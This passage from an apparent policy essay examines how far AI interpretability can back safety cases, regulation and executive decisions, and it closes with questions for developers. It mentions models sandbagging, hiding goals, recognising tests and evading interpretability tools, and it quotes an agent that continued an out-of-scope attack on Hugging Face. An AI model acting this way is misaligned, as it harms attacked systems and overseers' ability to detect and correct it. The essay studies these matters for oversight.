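To justify the original sentence, Anthropic would need to train similarly capable models to misbehave only when they think a situation is real, using cues as subtle as those in its audits. It would then need to count how often steering exposes the misbehavior.

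## Checking what laws, officials and company leaders expect

Lawmakers who require explanations of AI decisions, and company leaders who predict a reliable brain scan for AI, assume that people can find out certain things about a model. We can check these assumptions as we check the claims in a safety case, by asking which kind of understanding each one needs and whether current methods provide it.

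### Explanations under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's two main duties to explain high-risk systems require much less than a mechanistic explanation, though one stated reason for the law might suggest otherwise. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

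Article 13 requires companies that make high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to make them transparent enough for users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This kind of interpreting has little to do with interpretability research. An employer who sees that a candidate scored 70 needs to know what the score measures, how often it is wrong, and which kinds of applicant nobody has tested it on. Ordinary testing can provide this kind of understanding, which is prediction with a stated scope.

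Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Explaining the role mostly means describing office procedure, such as whether a person reviewed the score and could overrule it. Explaining the main elements requires a causal claim about a single case. If a bank refuses someone a loan, it can rerun the application with a higher income or without a missed payment to see which changes would have reversed the refusal. The bank is intervening on the inputs, so it doesn't need to look at activations.

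In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of a related right under data protection law. It held that handing over the algorithm would not be enough of an explanation, but that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be. A bank that only asked a language model why it refused the loan would have a weaker case, because the model's explanation could be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a clear but incorrect account of how it had added two numbers.

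Neither duty has much force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems from that same list, and the rules that classify them as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. So it is unclear whether someone refused a loan today could rely on Article 86.

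It is also unclear how transparent a system has to be. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

Another part of the Omnibus may matter more for advanced models. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, can now order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises and explain them. It can also appoint outside experts and impose daily penalties to compel a company to give correct and complete explanations during an inspection. But the regulation doesn't specify what kind of explanation is required. If inspectors ask why an agent deleted a database, the company may be able to find out by rerunning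 the event. If they ask whether the agent has a hidden harmful goal, no company can currently give a complete answer that is known to be correct. Inspectors should word their questions with this in mind and accept "we don't know" when it is true.

Developers of general-purpose models can also follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers loss of control over AI, among other risks. Developers who sign must justify their view that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Their evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and must guard against models that underperform on purpose. These are good requirements, and guarding against deliberate underperformance needs a causal intervention with a known success rate at revealing hidden abilities. Developers can choose their own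 methods, though, and don't have to examine a model's internals. European Parliament Research notes that following the Code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

### American plans and an international report

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets out policy and imposes no duties on developers. It notes that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes AI systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA.

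The plan doesn't exaggerate what researchers can do now, but it treats explaining a system's outputs as the way to predict future ones. Explaining one output doesn't provide an error rate for the next thousand, so a military buyer who mainly needs that rate will probably learn more from large, realistic tests. Explanation becomes more useful when the buyer can't test the system in conditions like those where it will be used, which may well be true in a war.

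The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This problem does call for work on models' internals. Researchers can use steering to look for it, but nobody has shown that steering reliably stops a model from recognising tests. The report recommends several layers of safeguards, an approach that doesn't depend on any one method working.

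*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends a standard form in which developers disclose what they understand about their models' internals. It also suggests tax credits, or preference in government purchasing, for models whose developers can demonstrate such understanding. However, ARI considers a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models unlikely.

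The usefulness of the disclosures would depend on what the form requires. ARI describes a feature that researchers labelled "word starts with the letter S" because it was active on words like "stream" and "store". It was very often inactive on "short". A developer could truthfully report finding this feature and still mislead readers about what it does. The form should require developers to state which safety claim a result supports, how often the method is wrong, and which inputs it has been tested on. Tax credits seem premature because officials can't yet say which results make a model safer, so they might pay for results that look impressive but don't improve safety.

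### A brain scan by 2027?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as doctors use an MRI scan. He worried that five to ten years might be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

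Anthropic looks unlikely to reach the 2027 goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' automated auditor, which read descriptions of activations, usually missed the hidden objective when it couldn't search the training data. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, wrote that auditing models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, quote him as saying that new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability, would be necessary to keep up. He seems to expect interpretability to help, but he probably wouldn't have written this if existing tools already detected most problems.

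It would also be hard to show that Anthropic had reached the goal. Researchers can't know that a tool detects most problems without some idea of how many there are, and they know only about the ones they have found or implanted. Similarly, Amodei says Anthropic had found over 30 million features, or concepts, in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

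It is too early to judge Amodei's longer-term forecast. He based his optimism partly on the circuit research that Anthropic's interpretability team has since made less central. That change doesn't refute the forecast, because a scan can find problems without explaining the whole model.

Amodei did not want governments to make such scans compulsory yet, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred that companies be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, though it doesn't single out interpretability. His caution about mandates still seems right, because companies could easily meet a scanning requirement with a weak scan, and a clean result might reassure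 the public more than it should.

### One layer among several

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in a personal capacity that interpretability will not reliably show whether an advanced AI is deceptive. He was criticising a view he used to hold, that developers must look inside an AI because a deceptive one can say whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a strict standard but doesn't apply that standard to interpretability.

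Nanda's objections are mostly about what researchers might miss. Their tools leave errors, and they have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases as well as clean mechanisms. A capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Above all, it is hard to show that a model contains no deception, because nobody knows whether understanding 99% of it would be enough. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned.

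One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. This would require a working replacement for the model, and the replacements built for circuit tracing are far too inaccurate without their error terms. A nearly complete replacement could also behave badly because of how its individually harmless parts combined.

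Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Amodei says progress is not all-or-nothing, and Nanda wants to keep investing in interpretability as one layer of protection. They also use different standards. Suppose officials start with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden harmful goal. A scan that detects 80% of such goals, with no false alarms, would meet Amodei's standard of "most". A clean result would lower the suspicion to about 2.2%. The scan would have to detect about 99.1% of such goals to lower it to 0.1%. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool could easily meet Amodei's standard and fall far short of Nanda's, particularly if deception is among the problems it is worst at detecting.

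The evidence since 2025 fits Nanda's position fairly well. He suggested using probes that need little compute as a first layer that triggers more compute-intensive checks, steering models so that they don't recognise tests, and examining internals to explain strange behaviour. Anthropic has since done all three. The results were useful, but none could show that a model has no hidden goal. Nanda's main forecast is about AI far more capable than people, though, so nobody has really tested it. He also made an exception for what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover. That exception is becoming important, since Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons.

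### Would evidence from internals convince anyone?

If interpretability revealed that a model was scheming, someone would still have to persuade executives, officials or the public to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone will rarely be enough. For example, a deception probe might become more active whenever researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape, although the model never tries to. Redwood doubts that this would convince the people who need persuading, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. It thinks they would need to see the model do something that many people could recognise as bad.

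Amodei expects the opposite. He attributes much of the disagreement over AI risk to a lack of solid evidence from real situations. In his view, researchers can't yet catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, so people are left with theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others laughable. If he is right, a tool that could read such thoughts would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

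Recent events support Redwood. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, investigators read one agent's written reasoning, which acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anyone can understand those words, and the attack had really happened. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security. By contrast, when Anthropic looked for unspoken doubts in Claude Mythos 5's activations after its own incidents, it called the results inconclusive even for its researchers. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has yet produced strong evidence of scheming from a model's internals and seen people ignore it.

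One reader replied to Redwood that researchers should take the argument as a challenge to communicate better. Another possible reply is that some internal evidence would alarm anybody even without suspicious behaviour, such as a model representing advanced bioengineering while writing a cake recipe. But baking involves yeast, enzymes and fermentation, so an outsider would have to trust the researchers that the "bioengineering" label was accurate.

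A better reply is that people often trust instruments they can't read. Few patients can interpret an MRI scan, but they accept what it shows because doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons later found. People could come to trust an interpretability tool in a similar way if it repeatedly predicted bad behaviour that they then saw for themselves. Redwood Research takes a similar view, allowing that a reading of a model's reasoning could be convincing if it also predicted what the model did. But no tool has such a track record with hidden goals that arose naturally.

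Redwood also describes several uses for internal evidence that don't require it to convince outsiders by itself. Researchers can use it to find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, as long as they don't search so hard that any model would look bad. Staff who believe the evidence can tighten their own safeguards. A developer could also commit in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to take a certain step if a detector gives a certain result. This last idea is promising for officials because people can agree on a threshold more calmly before they know whether a valuable model will cross it. It would work only if the detector's error rates were known and the developer avoided training the model to satisfy the detector.

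Redwood is concerned with showing that a model is dangerous, whereas developers usually cite interpretability to show that a model is safe. Outsiders have more reason to be sceptical of safety claims, because the developer wants to release the model, often controls access to its internals, and chooses which findings to publish. An outsider who can't check a worrying result may still want to act on it as a precaution, but has no similar reason to act on a reassuring one.

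### Testing the person who decides

A sound safety case can still fail to inform the person who approves it. Barrett and colleagues propose that this person write a Personal Understanding Statement, a short safety case whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the system and its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering.

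Nobody has to understand everything personally. For each part, decision-makers say whether they could reconstruct and defend the reasoning themselves or are relying on someone else, and in the second case they must justify that reliance. They also keep a register of what they don't understand. Each entry records how well they understand something and, separately, whether the decision depends on understanding it. An executive at RobotCorp who was relying on interpretability results might write:

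| Item | Do I understand it? | Does my decision depend on understanding it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the probe calculates its score | Only what it is for | No, I only need its error rate | Record the gap and continue |
| Whether the probe's test transcripts resemble the agent's real work | Partly | Yes | Learn more, or rely on a named expert and say why |
| Whether steering stopped the agent recognising tests | No, and neither does anybody else | Yes | Change the decision, or don't make it |

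The last row shows a problem that is especially serious for interpretability. Barrett and colleagues note that a chief executive may defer to a head of technology, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. In aviation, such a chain normally ends with somebody who knows how the part works, but for a model's internals it may end with researchers who don't know how those work. Each person may assume that the next one knows. Requiring everyone in the chain to keep a register would help expose this.

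Barrett and colleagues tried the method for twelve weeks on the RobotCorp scenario. Four people played the expert and the decision-maker, with support from a team leader and the method's original developer. They first planned to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company and hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming. But that case covered only Google's internal use and concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team narrowed the plan to a coding agent with more safeguards, then decided to invest in further controls and evidence instead of deploying it. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case.

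This suggests that the method can improve a plan, but the trial did not test whether it measures understanding. The team designed exercises, such as defending the case without help from an AI or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument, but did not try them on anyone. We don't know whether they can distinguish an executive who understands the case from one who was well briefed the night before. The team also had little evidence that the new controls would work, and did not assess how much risk would remain.

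Researchers could test this by planting errors in safety cases and checking whether people who do well in the exercises find more of them, just as they might test an auditing tool on a model organism. If high scorers found no more errors than anyone else, the statements would add little more than paperwork.

Even if an official passed a good test of understanding, they could still approve an argument they knew was weak because they were under pressure. But an official who had to write down that nobody knows whether the method works, and that their decision depends on it, would find it harder to claim later that the evidence had seemed strong.

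### What to ask a developer who cites interpretability

An official doesn't need to follow the mathematics of an experiment to ask useful questions about it. These should come before any technical briefing:

- *Which sentence in your safety case would you withdraw if this result turned out to be wrong?* If the developer can't name one, the result isn't supporting anything, and the official can set it aside.
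- *Does that sentence concern one event, most cases, all cases, or the absence of something? And did you predict the behaviour, change it, explain it, or identify a belief or goal?* The developer should be able to say why this kind of result is enough for this kind of claim.
- *Did you get the result on the exact version you want to release?* If not, the developer should say what training has happened since, and whether any of it rewarded the model for looking good to the same tool.
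- *How often has this method found a problem like the one you say is absent, and how often has it accused a healthy model?* "We have never found one" is not an answer to either part.
- *What did you learn from the model's internals that you couldn't have learned from its behaviour?* Sometimes the honest answer is "nothing", and then the behavioural evidence should be judged by itself.
- *What finding would have made you delay the release, and did you write that down beforehand?* If no finding would have, the investigation was not a test.
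- *Can someone with no stake in the release repeat the work?* That person would need access to the model's activations, and the freedom to publish an unfavourable result.
- *Who here can explain this result without notes or an AI assistant, and what does that person say nobody understands?* The official should put the question to that person directly, and ask what would happen if the part nobody understands turned out badly.
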